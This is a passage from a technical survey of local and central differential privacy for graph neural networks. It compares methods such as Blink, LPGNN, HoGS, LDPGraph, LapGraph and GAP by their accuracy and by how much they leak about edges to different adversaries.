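A server that runs Blink is carrying out a graph reconstruction attack on the reports. If it guesses that a pair has an edge, it is wrong with probability 1 − Pᵢⱼ, and if it guesses that there is none, it is wrong with probability Pᵢⱼ. As long as these probabilities are accurate, keeping the pairs with Pᵢⱼ above 0.5 therefore gives the lowest expected number of mistakes that any attacker with the same information can achieve. Xu and colleagues call the corresponding step of their own method "topology reconstruction".

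The next table shows what the hard version would recover from Cora if the phones used a tenth of the budget on degrees and, for simplicity, every pair had the same prior probability of an edge. Topology leakage penalises the attacker for both false and missed edges.

| Total ε | Real edges kept (of 5,278) | False edges kept | Topology leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 5,001 | 2,589 | 64% |
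| 5 | 5,163 | 442 | 90% |
| 6 | 5,231 | 74 | 98% |
| 8 | 5,270 | 2 | 99.8% |

The jump between ε = 3 and ε = 4 occurs because two yeses lift an ordinary pair above 50% only once ε reaches about 3.6. Accuracy improves over the same range. On Cora it rose from 71.0% at ε = 3 to 84.5% at ε = 5 in the rerun. On Citeseer and LastFM, which are sparser and have a slightly higher threshold, it did not improve until after ε = 4. By ε = 6, Blink is as accurate as a GNN that has the true graph, but the server has practically recovered that graph.

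None of this violates edge LDP. Zhu and colleagues write that Blink defends against link inference "at its source", but this is true only when ε is low. In a contact log as sparse as Cora, at ε = 5, two yeses about the employee and the journalist would put the probability that they met at 92%. The operator's repair step would calculate and store this probability, so anyone who later stole the file could read it without knowing how to run an attack.

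The server could also improve on Blink by using the features and labels, which Blink ignores when it estimates edges. Xu and colleagues replace the noisy degrees with the similarity of two people's features, which leaves the whole budget for the lists when the features are public. With a GCN on Cora, this raised accuracy at ε = 4 from Blink's 77.0% to 82.6%, but on Citeseer at ε = 3 it lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 66.3%. Accuracy probably fell on Citeseer because they treat cosine similarity as the probability of an edge. A cosine of 0.1 then counts as a 10% chance, although fewer than 0.1% of Citeseer's pairs have an edge, so the server accepts too many false edges. A better-calibrated prior based on features would help both the model and an attacker.

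A graph can be useful without being an accurate reconstruction. The graphs produced by degree-preserving randomised response can help to classify whole graphs even though hardly any of their edges are real. In node classification, a false edge between two papers on the same subject may do no harm. Since 18% of Cora's pairs share a subject, a server could in principle build a helpful graph out of mostly false edges. Blink does not attempt this. Its accuracy at higher budgets comes from estimating each pair correctly, and any improvement in those estimates also improves the reconstruction.

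### What the error bound guarantees

Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how far Blink's probabilities can be from the true adjacency matrix A. Let ‖A‖ be the number of 1s in the matrix, which is twice the number of edges. Then

E‖P − A‖ ≤ 2‖A‖ + n/(2ε_d),

where the left-hand side is the expected sum of the errors over all entries. They compare this with randomised response, whose expected error is n²/(1 + e^ε). On Cora at ε = 1, with a tenth of the budget for degrees, the bound is about 34,700 and the error of randomised response is about 1.97 million.

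An empty graph does better than either. It misses every edge and adds none, so its error is ‖A‖, or 10,556 for Cora. However large ε is, the bound never falls below 2‖A‖, the error of a graph with the right number of edges, all in the wrong places.

The bound is so weak because the proof uses the reports about a pair only to show that, on average, they do not make the estimate worse than the prior pᵢⱼ. The rest of the proof uses the prior alone. The errors on real edges add up to at most ‖A‖. The errors on all other pairs add up to at most the sum of the noisy degrees, which is ‖A‖ plus n/(2ε_d) for the noise that remains after the server clips low values. The bound therefore describes a server that has only a rough count of each person's contacts and no information about who they are. It does not limit reconstruction, because it is an upper bound on the error and a defender would need a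 lower bound.

At low budgets, the measured error is close to the bound, so Blink's full probability matrix is a worse estimate of the graph, by this measure, than an empty graph. At ε = 8, the error averages about one millionth per entry. Cora's matrix has 7.3 million entries, so the total error is around 7, compared with 10,556 for the empty graph. Even if the average were ten times higher, the server would have recovered more than 99% of the edges.

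### What a threshold can keep at a low ε

The hard version keeps a pair whose two noisy reports are both yes only if the prior odds of an edge exceed e^(−2ε_a). At ε = 1, with a tenth of the privacy budget used for degrees, the edge probability estimated from the noisy degrees alone must exceed 14%. In a graph like Cora, this is possible only for pairs of very well-connected papers.

Some of these papers will look well connected only because of the noise. With ε_d = 0.1, the noise on each degree has a scale of 10, so among 2,708 papers with 4 neighbours each, about five would appear to have more than 60. If two of those five both report a yes for each other, the server keeps the pair, although it almost certainly has no edge. Giving more of the privacy budget to degrees removes most of these false hubs but makes the reports less reliable. If degrees get nine tenths of the budget, the server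 keeps a pair with two yes reports only when its prior is above 45%.

Zhu and colleagues confirm that the hard graph has far fewer edges than the true one when ε is small. They present this as an advantage because fewer false edges reach the GNN, but it also means that the model's accuracy at these values of ε comes mostly from the features.

*EdgeRefine* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) carries this approach further. A single client holds the whole graph and sends a server one randomised answer per pair of nodes. The server ranks pairs by how much their noisy neighbour lists overlap and keeps the top pairs, up to a fixed fraction k of the true number of edges. This requires the exact edge count, and a complete privacy guarantee would require adding noise to that count. The table shows accuracy on Cora at ε = 2 for different values of k, with a GCN and with a graph attention network (GAT),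 which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Fraction kept | Edges | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26 | 71.1% | 75.0% |
| 1% | 52 | 71.8% | 75.1% |
| 10% | 527 | 70.0% | 71.6% |
| 50% | 2,639 | 67.8% | 66.5% |

On DBLP, a graph of 4,057 nodes and 3,528 edges, the best fraction was between 5% and 10%, but accuracy fell there too when the server kept half as many edges as the true graph has.

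Ding and colleagues also report that the hard version of Blink becomes less accurate as ε grows, which contradicts the original results. They attribute this to Blink keeping too many edges. In their rerun on DBLP at ε = 3.5, it kept about 87,000. If two phones had reported on each pair independently, only about 12,000 pairs would have had two yeses, and pairs with one yes and one no almost never pass the threshold in such a sparse graph. The higher number would make sense if the rerun drew one random answer per pair, as EdgeRefine does, and Blink then counted it twice. Their version of degree-preserving randomised response also kept about 243,000 edges on DBLP, where proper thinning should leave at most about 10,000. The comparison with these competing methods is therefore unreliable.

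In EdgeRefine's own experiments, with k fixed at 1%, a GCN's accuracy on Cora stayed between 72% and 73% for every ε from 0.5 to 3.5. The 52 edges touch at most 104 of the 2,708 papers, and the model classifies the rest from their own features.

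## Randomising features and labels, and building synthetic graphs

Blink and degree-preserving randomised response protect a person's edges, but other methods called "locally private GNNs" protect only their features or labels. In the contact-tracing app, these other methods would add noise to users' ages and illnesses while the server kept the true contact log. A model trained this way can leak its training graph however small ε is, because ε doesn't apply to the edges.

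### Hiding features from a server that knows the graph

The standard example is LPGNN, introduced in *Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez, 2020) for services like a messaging app. The server already has a record of who talks to whom, and the aim is to learn from private data on the phones, such as lists of installed apps.

The main obstacle is the number of features. Each Cora paper has 1,433. If a phone divided ε = 1 equally among them, each answer would be almost pure noise. LPGNN's multi-bit mechanism therefore reports on only a few:

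1. The phone picks m of the d features at random.
2. For each chosen feature x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it reports +1 with probability 1/(e^(ε/m) + 1) + x(e^(ε/m) − 1)/(e^(ε/m) + 1), and −1 otherwise.
3. It reports 0 for all the other features.
4. The server converts each reported value x* into x′ = (d/2m) · (e^(ε/m) + 1)/(e^(ε/m) − 1) · x* + ½, which on average equals the true value.

This satisfies ε-LDP for the whole feature vector, so the guarantee holds even between two people who differ in every feature. The error is smallest when m is ε/2.18, rounded down but never below 1, so each phone reports on a single feature for any ε under 4.36. At ε = 1 on Cora, the server turns that one answer into either 1,551 or −1,550 and sets the other 1,432 features to ½. Each estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is about 41, while the true value is 0 or 1.

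A GNN already averages over neighbours, which reduces the noise, but most nodes have too few neighbours for this to help much. LPGNN therefore averages repeatedly before the GNN starts, so each node collects features from up to 16 steps away. It leaves out the node's own vector at each step to avoid counting the same noise too often. At ε = 0.01, the repeated averaging raised accuracy by over 20% on the sparse graphs Cora and Pubmed, and by about 6% and 10% on the denser Facebook and LastFM graphs. On the denser graphs, accuracy fell again after four steps because averaging over too many nodes gives them all similar features.

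The table shows accuracy when only the features are noisy and the server has the true training labels.

| Graph | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 68.0% | 64.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Pubmed | 78.9% | 82.7% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Facebook | 85.8% | 91.0% | 92.7% | 92.9% |
| LastFM | 75.6% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

At ε = 0.01, the model's 68% accuracy must come from the graph and the labels, because the reports contain almost no information about the features. Each phone sends one answer that is true 50.25% of the time. All 2,708 Cora reports together carry at most about 0.05 bits of information about the features, while a single truthful yes-or-no answer can carry a whole bit. Each phone's random report works as a fingerprint, and averaging spreads it to nearby nodes, as in the analysis of random features by Wu, Fang and colleagues. Papers in the same part of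 the graph end up with similar vectors, and the model learns from the labels which subject each part belongs to.

Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez conclude instead that even very noisy features are worth collecting. With noisy labels at ε = 1, features at ε = 0.01 gave 63.0% accuracy on Cora, while purely random features gave 26.4%. But their random features were all numbers between 0 and 1, and the shared average of ½ probably obscured the differences between nodes. On Pubmed, accuracy in the same test fell from 78.9% to 74.9% as the feature budget rose from 0.01 to 1.

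For labels, the phone uses randomised response over all c classes, reporting the true class with probability e^ε/(e^ε + c − 1) and otherwise picking one of the others at random. At ε = 1, with Cora's seven classes, 31% of the reported labels are true. For each node, the server averages the noisy labels of nodes up to several steps away in the graph and takes the most common class as the corrected label. During training it applies the same randomisation and averaging to the GNN's predictions before comparing them with the corrected labels. The server has no true labels for detecting overfitting, so it rejects any model that matches more than 31% of the noisy labels, which is the most a perfect model would be expected to match. With ε = 1 for features and another 1 for labels, accuracy on Cora was 69.3%, compared with 25.5% for ordinary training on the noisy labels.

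LPGNN needs the true edges for both kinds of averaging. It doesn't protect against graph reconstruction, and Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez leave protecting the graph to future work.

In *Local Differential Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, Bhaila, Huang and colleagues (2023) also give the server the true graph. Each user randomises m features and sends random values for the rest, whereas LPGNN sends zeros. The server counts how often each value appears in a node's neighbourhood, corrects the count for the known error rates, and assigns the most likely value to the node. It recovers labels in the same way, and also trains the GNN to match the estimated mix of labels in whole clusters of the graph. With ten features at ε = 1 each and a label at ε = 1, accuracy was 67.5% on a version of Cora with its features merged into 58. LPGNN reached 34.1%, but it was also made to report ten features instead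 of the number given by its own formula. The paper understates the total privacy budget. For Citeseer, they reduce the total for features from 10 to 8.3 because users choose the ten features at random. But each user still sends randomised versions of ten real values, so if two users differ in every feature, their probabilities of sending the same report can differ by a factor of e^10. At ε = 0.1 per feature, the total is likewise 1, not the 0.3 they state.

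Newer methods still focus on features. *Going Deeper into Locally Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies the number of features and the size of the neighbourhood as the two main influences on accuracy. In *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (2026), users choose their own privacy levels, and their phones randomise those choices along with the features.

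### Rebuilding links and features together

If the edges are private too, the server has only a noisy graph to average over. Solitude, by Lin and colleagues, still averages over it, although many of a node's neighbours may be false. HoGS, by Xu and colleagues, relies on homophily in both directions, treating similar features as evidence of an edge and an edge as evidence of similar features.

Each phone sends everything in one round. It uses a share s of its budget for features, so ε_f = sε, and the rest for the neighbour list, so ε_a = (1 − s)ε. It applies randomised response to every entry in the list and sends a noisy 0 or 1 for every feature. The server then takes three steps:

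1. It computes the cosine similarity of two people's noisy features and treats it as the prior probability of an edge.
2. It updates this prior with the two reports about the pair, as Blink does, and keeps the edge if the result exceeds a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9.
3. It replaces each person's features with a weighted average of their likely neighbours' features, and may repeat this once or skip it.

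The similarity in step 1 can be useless. Xu and colleagues found that a small s worked best on Cora. Suppose ε = 4 and s = 0.1, so that ε_f = 0.4. A paper has about 18 ones among its 1,433 features, but the noise flips 40% of the entries, so its report contains about 580 ones. Any two reports have a similarity of about 0.4, whether or not the papers have anything in common. Two yeses about an edge raise this to 0.999, and any other pair of answers leaves it below 0.5. The server therefore keeps exactly the pairs with two yeses, whatever their features.

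On LastFM a larger s was better, because the artists people like strongly predict which country they live in. With private features, HoGS was the most accurate method with a GCN on Cora, Citeseer and LastFM at budgets from 3 to 8, but its lead at ε = 3 was small. With public features, the phones can use the whole budget for neighbour lists. The table compares HoGS with Blink in that setting, using two kinds of GNN.

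| Graph | ε | GraphSAGE: Blink | GraphSAGE: HoGS | GAT: Blink | GAT: HoGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3 | 71.7% | 77.4% | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| Cora | 5 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Citeseer | 3 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 73.5% | 54.6% |
| Citeseer | 5 | 77.3% | 79.0% | 73.4% | 76.5% |
| LastFM | 3 | 71.9% | 80.5% | 71.1% | 50.9% |
| LastFM | 5 | 79.2% | 86.6% | 78.5% | 83.9% |

At ε = 3, the graph HoGS builds includes many false edges. GraphSAGE can still rely on a node's own features, but a GAT uses the features of false neighbours to compute each neighbour's weight.

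At the same ε, the guarantee for features is much weaker than LPGNN's because it covers only one entry of the feature vector, just as edge LDP covers one entry of the neighbour list. Replacing a paper's 18 words with 18 others changes 36 entries, so even at ε_f = 0.4 the budget for hiding that difference is 36 × 0.4 = 14.4.

### Counting contacts by group

HoGS collects the full list from each phone. LDPGen, which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2017 together with edge LDP, collects much less. The server divides the users into groups, and each phone reports how many contacts its owner has in each group. One contact changes a single count by 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε on every count is enough, however many groups there are. The server then groups users with similar counts together, collects counts for the new groups, and generates a random graph that fits the reported counts. All the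 rounds use the same contact list, so they have to share the privacy budget.

Qin and colleagues designed LDPGen to preserve the statistics of social networks, not to train GNNs. When Xu and colleagues trained GCNs and GATs on its graphs, accuracy hardly improved as ε grew. Most people have the wrong neighbours in the generated graph, even though its overall structure may be right.

*Leveraging Homophily under Local Differential Privacy for Effective Graph Neural Networks* (Xie, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gets better results by grouping people by class. Its method, HPGR, assumes that the server knows everyone's features and some of the labels. The server predicts the missing labels from the features and sends the classes to the phones. Each phone replies once, with a noisy count of contacts per class and a randomised neighbour list.

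The server learns very little from a single count, because with half of ε = 1 allocated to the counts, the noise in each has a standard deviation of 2.8, and a typical Cora paper has only four neighbours in all. But a class contains about 390 papers, and their counts of neighbours within the class add up to about 1,200, with an error of only about 56. This total is twice the number of links within the class, because both papers count each link. The server can therefore measure homophily accurately without learning much about any one paper. It uses these totals and the noisy degrees to estimate how likely each edge is, then updates the estimates with the neighbour lists.

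The table gives the accuracy of a GCN that uses the estimated probabilities as edge weights. The second column is for a neural network that ignores the graph. Computers is a graph of Amazon products.

| Graph | No graph | Blink, ε = 1 | HPGR, ε = 1 | Blink, ε = 3 | HPGR, ε = 3 | Blink, ε = 5 | HPGR, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.7% | 58.0% | 74.1% | 67.6% | 76.2% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
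| Computers | 82.7% | 28.8% | 81.7% | 58.8% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 87.3% |
| LastFM | 70.7% | 42.0% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 76.1% |
| Facebook | 74.7% | 57.4% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 84.3% | 85.5% |

HPGR is far better than this version of Blink at ε = 1, but no better than ignoring the graph. At that budget, it mostly links nodes that the server already predicts to be in the same class. The GCN then averages over nodes with similar predicted labels, which adds little to the predictions.

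### LDPGraph

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LDPGraph*, return to LDPGen's original aim of releasing a synthetic graph for general analysis. They argue that degrees and group counts miss how often a person's contacts know each other, and add triangle counts. A phone can't count triangles alone, because it doesn't know which of its owner's contacts have met. The method therefore needs two rounds:

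1. Each phone sends its owner's degree with Laplace noise, using 0.2ε, and half of the neighbour list after randomised response, using 0.4ε. Only one phone reports on each pair. The server combines the lists into a noisy graph and sends it to every phone.
2. Each phone takes its owner's true contacts and counts how many pairs of them have an edge in the noisy graph. It adds Laplace noise to this count and to the total number of pairs, using the remaining 0.4ε. It then corrects the count for the entries that randomised response flipped, and sends the result.

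The correction is

t = (t′ − ps) / (1 − 2p),

where t′ is the count from the noisy graph and s the number of pairs of contacts, both with their Laplace noise, and p is the probability that randomised response flips an entry. In the four-person log, C has three pairs of contacts, and only A and B have met. If p is 0.27, the expected count is 0.73 + 2 × 0.27 = 1.27, and the formula turns this back into 1.

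The Laplace noise has to be large because one contact can be part of many triangles. The server sets a limit θ for each person, close to their noisy degree, and a phone with more than θ contacts ignores some at random. The noise then has scale θ/0.4ε. On a Facebook friendship graph with 4,039 people, the average person has 44 friends and so can be in at most 946 triangles. At ε = 1, noise gives that person's triangle count a standard deviation of about 850 after the correction, so only patterns across many people can be detected.

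Next, the server adjusts the noisy numbers so that nobody has more triangles than their degree allows. It groups people with similar triangle counts, adds random edges within each group to create the triangles, and then adds edges between groups until the degrees are about right.

Dong and colleagues tested privacy budgets from 0.5 to 3 on four graphs with 2,277 to 81,306 nodes. On the Facebook graph at ε = 1, their method's error in modularity, a measure of how clearly a graph splits into communities, was 65% lower than that of the best of three competing methods, which included LDPGen. Its error in transitivity, the share of connected triples that form triangles, was 80% lower. On the largest graph, from Twitter, a method that collected only degrees reproduced the degree distribution slightly better at small budgets.

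The server doesn't use the noisy lists to decide who is connected to whom in the synthetic graph, so two friends are no more likely to share an edge there than two strangers with the same noisy counts. Someone who sees only the synthetic graph therefore learns very little about particular friendships. The graph is also unlikely to help a GNN classify people, though Dong and colleagues did not test this.

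The server itself receives more information. A friendship affects one neighbour list, two degrees and two triangle counts, so LDPGraph's ε-edge LDP gives a relationship DP budget of 0.4ε + 2 × 0.2ε + 2 × 0.4ε = 1.6ε.

The second round also requires a large download. After randomised response at ε = 1, about 40% of all entries are 1s, so each phone would have to download about 413 MB for the Twitter graph. It couldn't request only the entries about its owner's contacts, because the request would reveal who they are. Dong and colleagues estimate that the download grows only with the number of real edges, because the server needs to send only the 1s, but randomised response adds many more 1s.

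### When features predict edges

HoGS and HPGR guess edges from features, and an attacker can do the same. Such guesses don't violate edge LDP, which limits only how much the phones' reports about an edge add to them. Someone whose phone sent a completely random neighbour list would still be linked to people with similar features in the rebuilt graph.

A successful attack on such a model may therefore reveal little new information. At ε = 1, an attacker who extracted HPGR's graph would mostly learn which people have the same predicted class, which anyone with the features could work out without the model. An outsider without the features would learn something new, and edge LDP on the neighbour lists would not limit this.

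When the features are private, as in HoGS, the noise added to them must also stop people from guessing edges. A privacy guarantee for each entry may not do this, because the similarity between two nodes depends on many entries at once. Suppose two Cora papers have 18 words each and share nine of them. The table shows how many 1s their noisy reports have in common, compared with two papers that share no words.

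| ε_f | Nine shared words | No shared words | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 233.9 | 233.6 | 14 |
| 2 | 28.8 | 23.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

At ε_f = 0.4, the reports don't show which papers are similar, but at ε_f = 5 they show it so clearly that anyone who has them can guess edges about as well as with the true features. Xu and colleagues searched settings with ε_f as high as 7.2.

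The correlation also lets the server learn about a person from their contacts' reports. Suppose C's nine contacts all have a certain illness if C does, and none of them have it otherwise. If each contact's phone reports on the illness at ε = 1, the majority of the nine reports is right 93% of the time. The server can therefore infer C's illness even if C's phone sends nothing. HoGS uses the same kind of averaging to repair features.

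A server can learn who is likely to know whom even without any features. *Signal Recovery from Random Dot-Product Graphs Under Local Differential Privacy* studies random graphs in which every person has a hidden position, and the positions of two people determine the probability of an edge between them. Randomised response at ε = 1 turns a probability P into 0.27 + 0.46P. Edge LDP doesn't hide the positions, because the server can correct for this known distortion, and its estimates approach the true positions as the graph grows.

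## Central differential privacy and the adversaries each model stops

An operator who holds the true contact log can still limit what a model reveals about it. The operator can add noise to the graph before training, to the sums inside the GNN, or to the updates that train its weights. Under central edge privacy, two graphs are neighbouring if they differ in one undirected edge, so ε covers the whole relationship. The comparable figure under local privacy is the total budget for a pair, which is ε if one phone reports on the pair and 2ε if both do.

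### Perturbing the graph before training

Wu, Long and colleagues adapted EdgeRand from an earlier method for clustering nodes. It is randomised response, run by the operator. For each pair of people, the operator leaves the entry alone with probability 1 − s and otherwise replaces it with the result of a fair coin toss. An entry therefore changes with probability s/2, which gives

ε = ln(2/s − 1).

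At ε = 1, s is 0.538 and 27% of the entries flip. The noisy graph has the same distribution as one that a server would assemble from phones at the same ε if one phone reported on each pair. An app that plans to use EdgeRand could therefore move the coin tosses to the phones and train an equally accurate model without ever collecting the log.

EdgeRand also has the density problem of randomised response, so Wu, Long and colleagues designed a second mechanism, LapGraph, which Fu and colleagues call LapEdge:

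1. The operator counts the edges and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε₁ to get a target T.
2. It adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε₂ to the entry for every pair.
3. It keeps the T largest entries as edges and sets the rest to 0.

Adding or removing one edge changes the edge count by 1 and one entry of the adjacency matrix by 1, so the total privacy budget is ε₁ + ε₂. Yuan and colleagues describe an older graph-publishing method, the Top-m Filter, that works the same way.

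Estimating the edge count takes very little of the privacy budget. With 1% of a total budget of ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 141, less than 3% of Cora's 5,278 edges. The table shows each mechanism's expected result on Cora with that split.

| ε | EdgeRand: real edges | EdgeRand: false edges | LapGraph: real edges | LapGraph: false edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,858 | 984,000 | 20 | 5,258 |
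| 3 | 5,028 | 174,000 | 144 | 5,134 |
| 5 | 5,243 | 24,500 | 893 | 4,385 |
| 7 | 5,273 | 3,330 | 3,106 | 2,172 |

LapGraph solves the storage problem, but its edges are no more trustworthy. At ε = 1, about one edge in 260 is real under either mechanism. Wu, Long and colleagues proved that no attack on an ε-edge-private model can do much better, because

precision ≤ e^ε · k,

where k is the density of the graph. For Cora at ε = 1 the limit is 0.39%, and both noisy graphs come very close to it. The proof assumes that the attacker starts from the density alone. A customer who supplies the features, as in the LinkTeller attack, knows more than that. Among papers that share a subject class, 0.65% of pairs have an edge, and the limit for those pairs is 1.8%.

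Phones could imitate most of LapGraph by adding Laplace noise to their own entries. The trusted operator contributes only an edge count that uses little of the privacy budget, and phones would need more of the budget to produce an equally accurate count. If each of 2,708 phones used a hundredth of ε = 1 to count its own edges, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of about 7,400, more than the number of edges in Cora. With a tenth of the budget, it would be about 740.

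With both mechanisms, the server uses the noisy graph for training and prediction. Everything computed after the noise is added is post-processing, so customers can send unlimited queries without increasing the privacy loss. If the model later makes predictions on a different graph, the operator perturbs that graph too, and the total privacy loss stays at ε by parallel composition as long as the two graphs share no edges.

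Other central mechanisms summarise the graph before adding noise. PrivGraph, by Yuan and colleagues, divides the nodes into communities and generates a synthetic graph from noisy information about the edges within and between them. Fu and colleagues describe two more. LPGNet adds Laplace noise to the number of edges between each node and each cluster of nodes, then gives the model the noisy counts as features. Eclipse compresses the adjacency matrix into a few dominant patterns and adds Laplace noise to the numbers that measure each pattern's strength.

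### Noisy aggregation

A GNN uses edges only to combine neighbours' vectors, so an operator can leave the graph as it is and add noise to the combined vectors. *GAP* does this in three stages:

1. An encoder, which is an ordinary neural network trained on features and labels without any edges, turns each node's features into a short vector. The operator scales every vector to length 1.
2. For each node, the operator sums the vectors of its neighbours, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the sum, and scales the result back to length 1. It repeats this K times, each time starting from the previous noisy vectors, and stores the results of every round.
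3. A classifier learns to predict labels from the stored vectors and never uses the edges again.

The noise is sufficient because every vector is scaled to length 1. Deleting the edge between C and D therefore moves each of their sums by 1, whoever they are and however many other contacts they have. If C's vector had length 1,000, the deletion would move D's sum by 1,000, and noise large enough to hide that would also hide everything else. An average would be harder to protect than a sum, because it also depends on the number of neighbours, which is private.

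The second round might seem to need more noise, because C's altered vector now enters the sums of A and B. But the second round starts from noisy vectors that the first round has already paid for. If those are held fixed, the edge between C and D again affects only two sums, by 1 each. The privacy losses of the rounds then add up by composition, and the paper gives the total as

ε = K/(2σ²) + √(2K ln(1/δ))/σ.

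This formula treats edges as directed, so that deleting one changes a single sum. *PriDyG* points out that an undirected edge changes two, which raises the sensitivity from 1 to √2. The correct total for a friendship is therefore

ε = K/σ² + 2√(K ln(1/δ))/σ.

When δ is one in a million, noise that gives ε = 1 under the directed formula gives ε = 1.4 under the undirected one, and noise that gives ε = 4 gives ε = 5.8. The Facebook friendships in GAP's experiments are undirected, so GAP's reported budgets for them are too low by about this much if the guarantee is meant to cover a whole friendship.

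For two rounds at ε = 1 with undirected edges, σ has to be 10.7. GAP's vectors have 16 numbers each, so the noise vector has a typical length of 10.7 × √16, or about 43. For a Cora paper with four citations, the neighbours' vectors add up to a length of at most 4, far less than the noise. Noisy aggregation suits dense graphs better, because a Reddit post with 200 similar neighbours produces a sum of length close to 200, well above the noise.

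The encoder matters for the same reason. Without it, Cora's vectors would have 1,433 numbers and the noise would have a length of about 405. Training the encoder separately also saves privacy budget. A normal GNN recomputes its sums after every change to the weights, so two layers and 100 training steps would require 200 noisy releases instead of two. With the same σ, ε would rise from 1 to about 12.

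The operator can also use the stored vectors to make predictions about anyone already in the graph without using more of the privacy budget. If the operator reruns the aggregation on the full log for each of M updates to include new edges, the total budget grows to Mε. Halving the budget at every update would keep the total finite, but the tenth update would get less than a thousandth of the total. PriDyG instead aggregates only the new edges and adds the noisy result to the stored sums. Each edge enters only one batch, so by parallel composition the budget stays at ε however often the operator retrains. The method misses some paths that combine old and new edges, and the noise builds up with every batch. It also requires the app to log each contact only once.

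Extra layers could also add less privacy loss than the formula implies. In *Convergent Privacy Framework with Contractive GNN Layers for Multi-hop Aggregations*, Zheng (2025) proves that the privacy loss can level off as the number of layers grows, if every layer is contractive. A contractive layer brings any two inputs closer together, so the effect of an edge on early layers fades in later ones. Such arguments usually assume that the attacker sees only the final output, whereas GAP's guarantee covers the vectors from every round.

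### Noise in the gradients

Most private machine learning adds noise to the training updates. For each training example, the operator computes a gradient, the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. The operator then shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise and updates the weights. This method, DP-SGD, works because in ordinary data one record affects one gradient.

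In a GNN, one edge can affect the outputs of many nodes. With two layers and at most 100 contacts per person, deleting the edge between C and D can change the outputs of both of them and all their other contacts, up to 200 people. The noise has to be large enough to hide the combined change in all their gradients. The *GAP* paper describes an adaptation by Daigavane and colleagues that reduces the number of people affected by limiting each node's degree and using a single layer.

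Even if the noise is sufficient, the guarantee covers only the weights. An untrained GCN has random weights that don't depend on any edge, so ε = 0 for them. Yet the similarity attack of Wu, Fang and colleagues reached an AUC of 99.8% on such a model's embeddings of Cora. Better private training cannot stop this leak, because it comes from the edges the model uses to make predictions.

Daigavane and colleagues suggest also adding noise to the aggregation at prediction time. This uses additional privacy budget, and fresh noise for every query would use more each time. An operator could avoid this repeated use by computing the noisy sums once and storing them, which is most of what GAP already does.

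Private gradients make more sense when the model will be used on a different graph from the one it was trained on. A health agency could train a model on its own contact log and publish the weights for agencies in other countries to use on theirs. At a low ε, the published weights would reveal little about the original log, but the other agencies would still need to protect their own predictions.

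### How noisy aggregation limits edge inference

Wu, Fang and colleagues proved a limit on edge inference for a more general kind of noisy aggregation, in which each layer also has trained weights. Each layer scales its input vectors to length 1, multiplies them by a weight matrix Wₗ, combines them over neighbours and adds Gaussian noise. For any pair of nodes and any attack,

FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − √(1 − exp(−C Σ‖Wₗ‖²/σ²)).

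The left-hand side is the sum of the two error rates in deciding whether this one edge exists, and random guessing gives a sum of 1. The norm ‖Wₗ‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix Wₗ can stretch a vector, and the sum runs over the layers. C is 1 for a GCN and for layers that take a mean or a sum, and 4 for a GAT and for layers that take a maximum.

When a layer sums its inputs, one edge can change the layer's output at each of the edge's two ends by at most ‖Wₗ‖. With the added noise, this limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily an observer can tell two distributions apart, to ‖Wₗ‖²/σ². The proof adds up the divergences of all the layers and uses a general inequality to convert the total into a minimum error for the attacker. Because the total includes every layer's output, this minimum holds even for an attacker who has all the embeddings and the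 weights.

The table gives the limit for a GCN whose layers all have the same norm. The last column gives a sharper limit, found by treating the layers as a series of Gaussian mechanisms and calculating the error of the best possible test.

| Layers | Norm of each weight matrix | σ | Limit from the theorem | Sharper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
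| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.000002 | 0.01 |

Each extra layer uses the edge again, which weakens the limit. Large weights weaken it faster because the limit depends on the square of their norm. A norm of 10 with σ = 4 gives no better protection than a norm of 1 with σ = 0.4.

Training tends to increase the norms, because a model can reduce its error under noise by lengthening the vectors until they stand out from it, which cancels the protection. In the experiments of Wu, Fang and colleagues, the norms grew rapidly as they increased the noise or the number of features, until the theorem guaranteed practically no protection. Keeping each norm close to 1 during training prevents this. GAP avoids the problem because it has no weights between the scaling and the noise.

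Some attacks fail even where the theorem guarantees nothing, but an attack can also succeed despite a guarantee. Guo, Liu and colleagues report in *GRASP* that noise can lower the similarity of all pairs without changing their order much, and a similarity attack needs only the order.

Wu, Fang and colleagues also give a limit for randomised response, 1 − √(1 − e^(−ε)), which is 0.20 at ε = 1. This limit understates the protection too, because the exact minimum for a single randomised answer is 2/(1 + e^ε), or 0.54 at the same ε.

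### Five adversaries

The choice between local and central privacy depends on who might try to learn the edges. In the table, "ε" means the stated budget limits what the adversary can learn about an edge, and "none" means the mechanism gives no protection. With local collection, the server must use only the noisy reports. With private gradients, the model predicts on the true graph.

| Adversary | Local collection | EdgeRand or LapGraph | GAP | Private gradients |
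|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who queries the model | ε | ε | ε | None |
| Someone who has only the weights | ε | ε | ε | ε |
| A company that receives the embeddings | ε | ε | ε | None |
| A thief who copies the server's data | ε | None | None | None |
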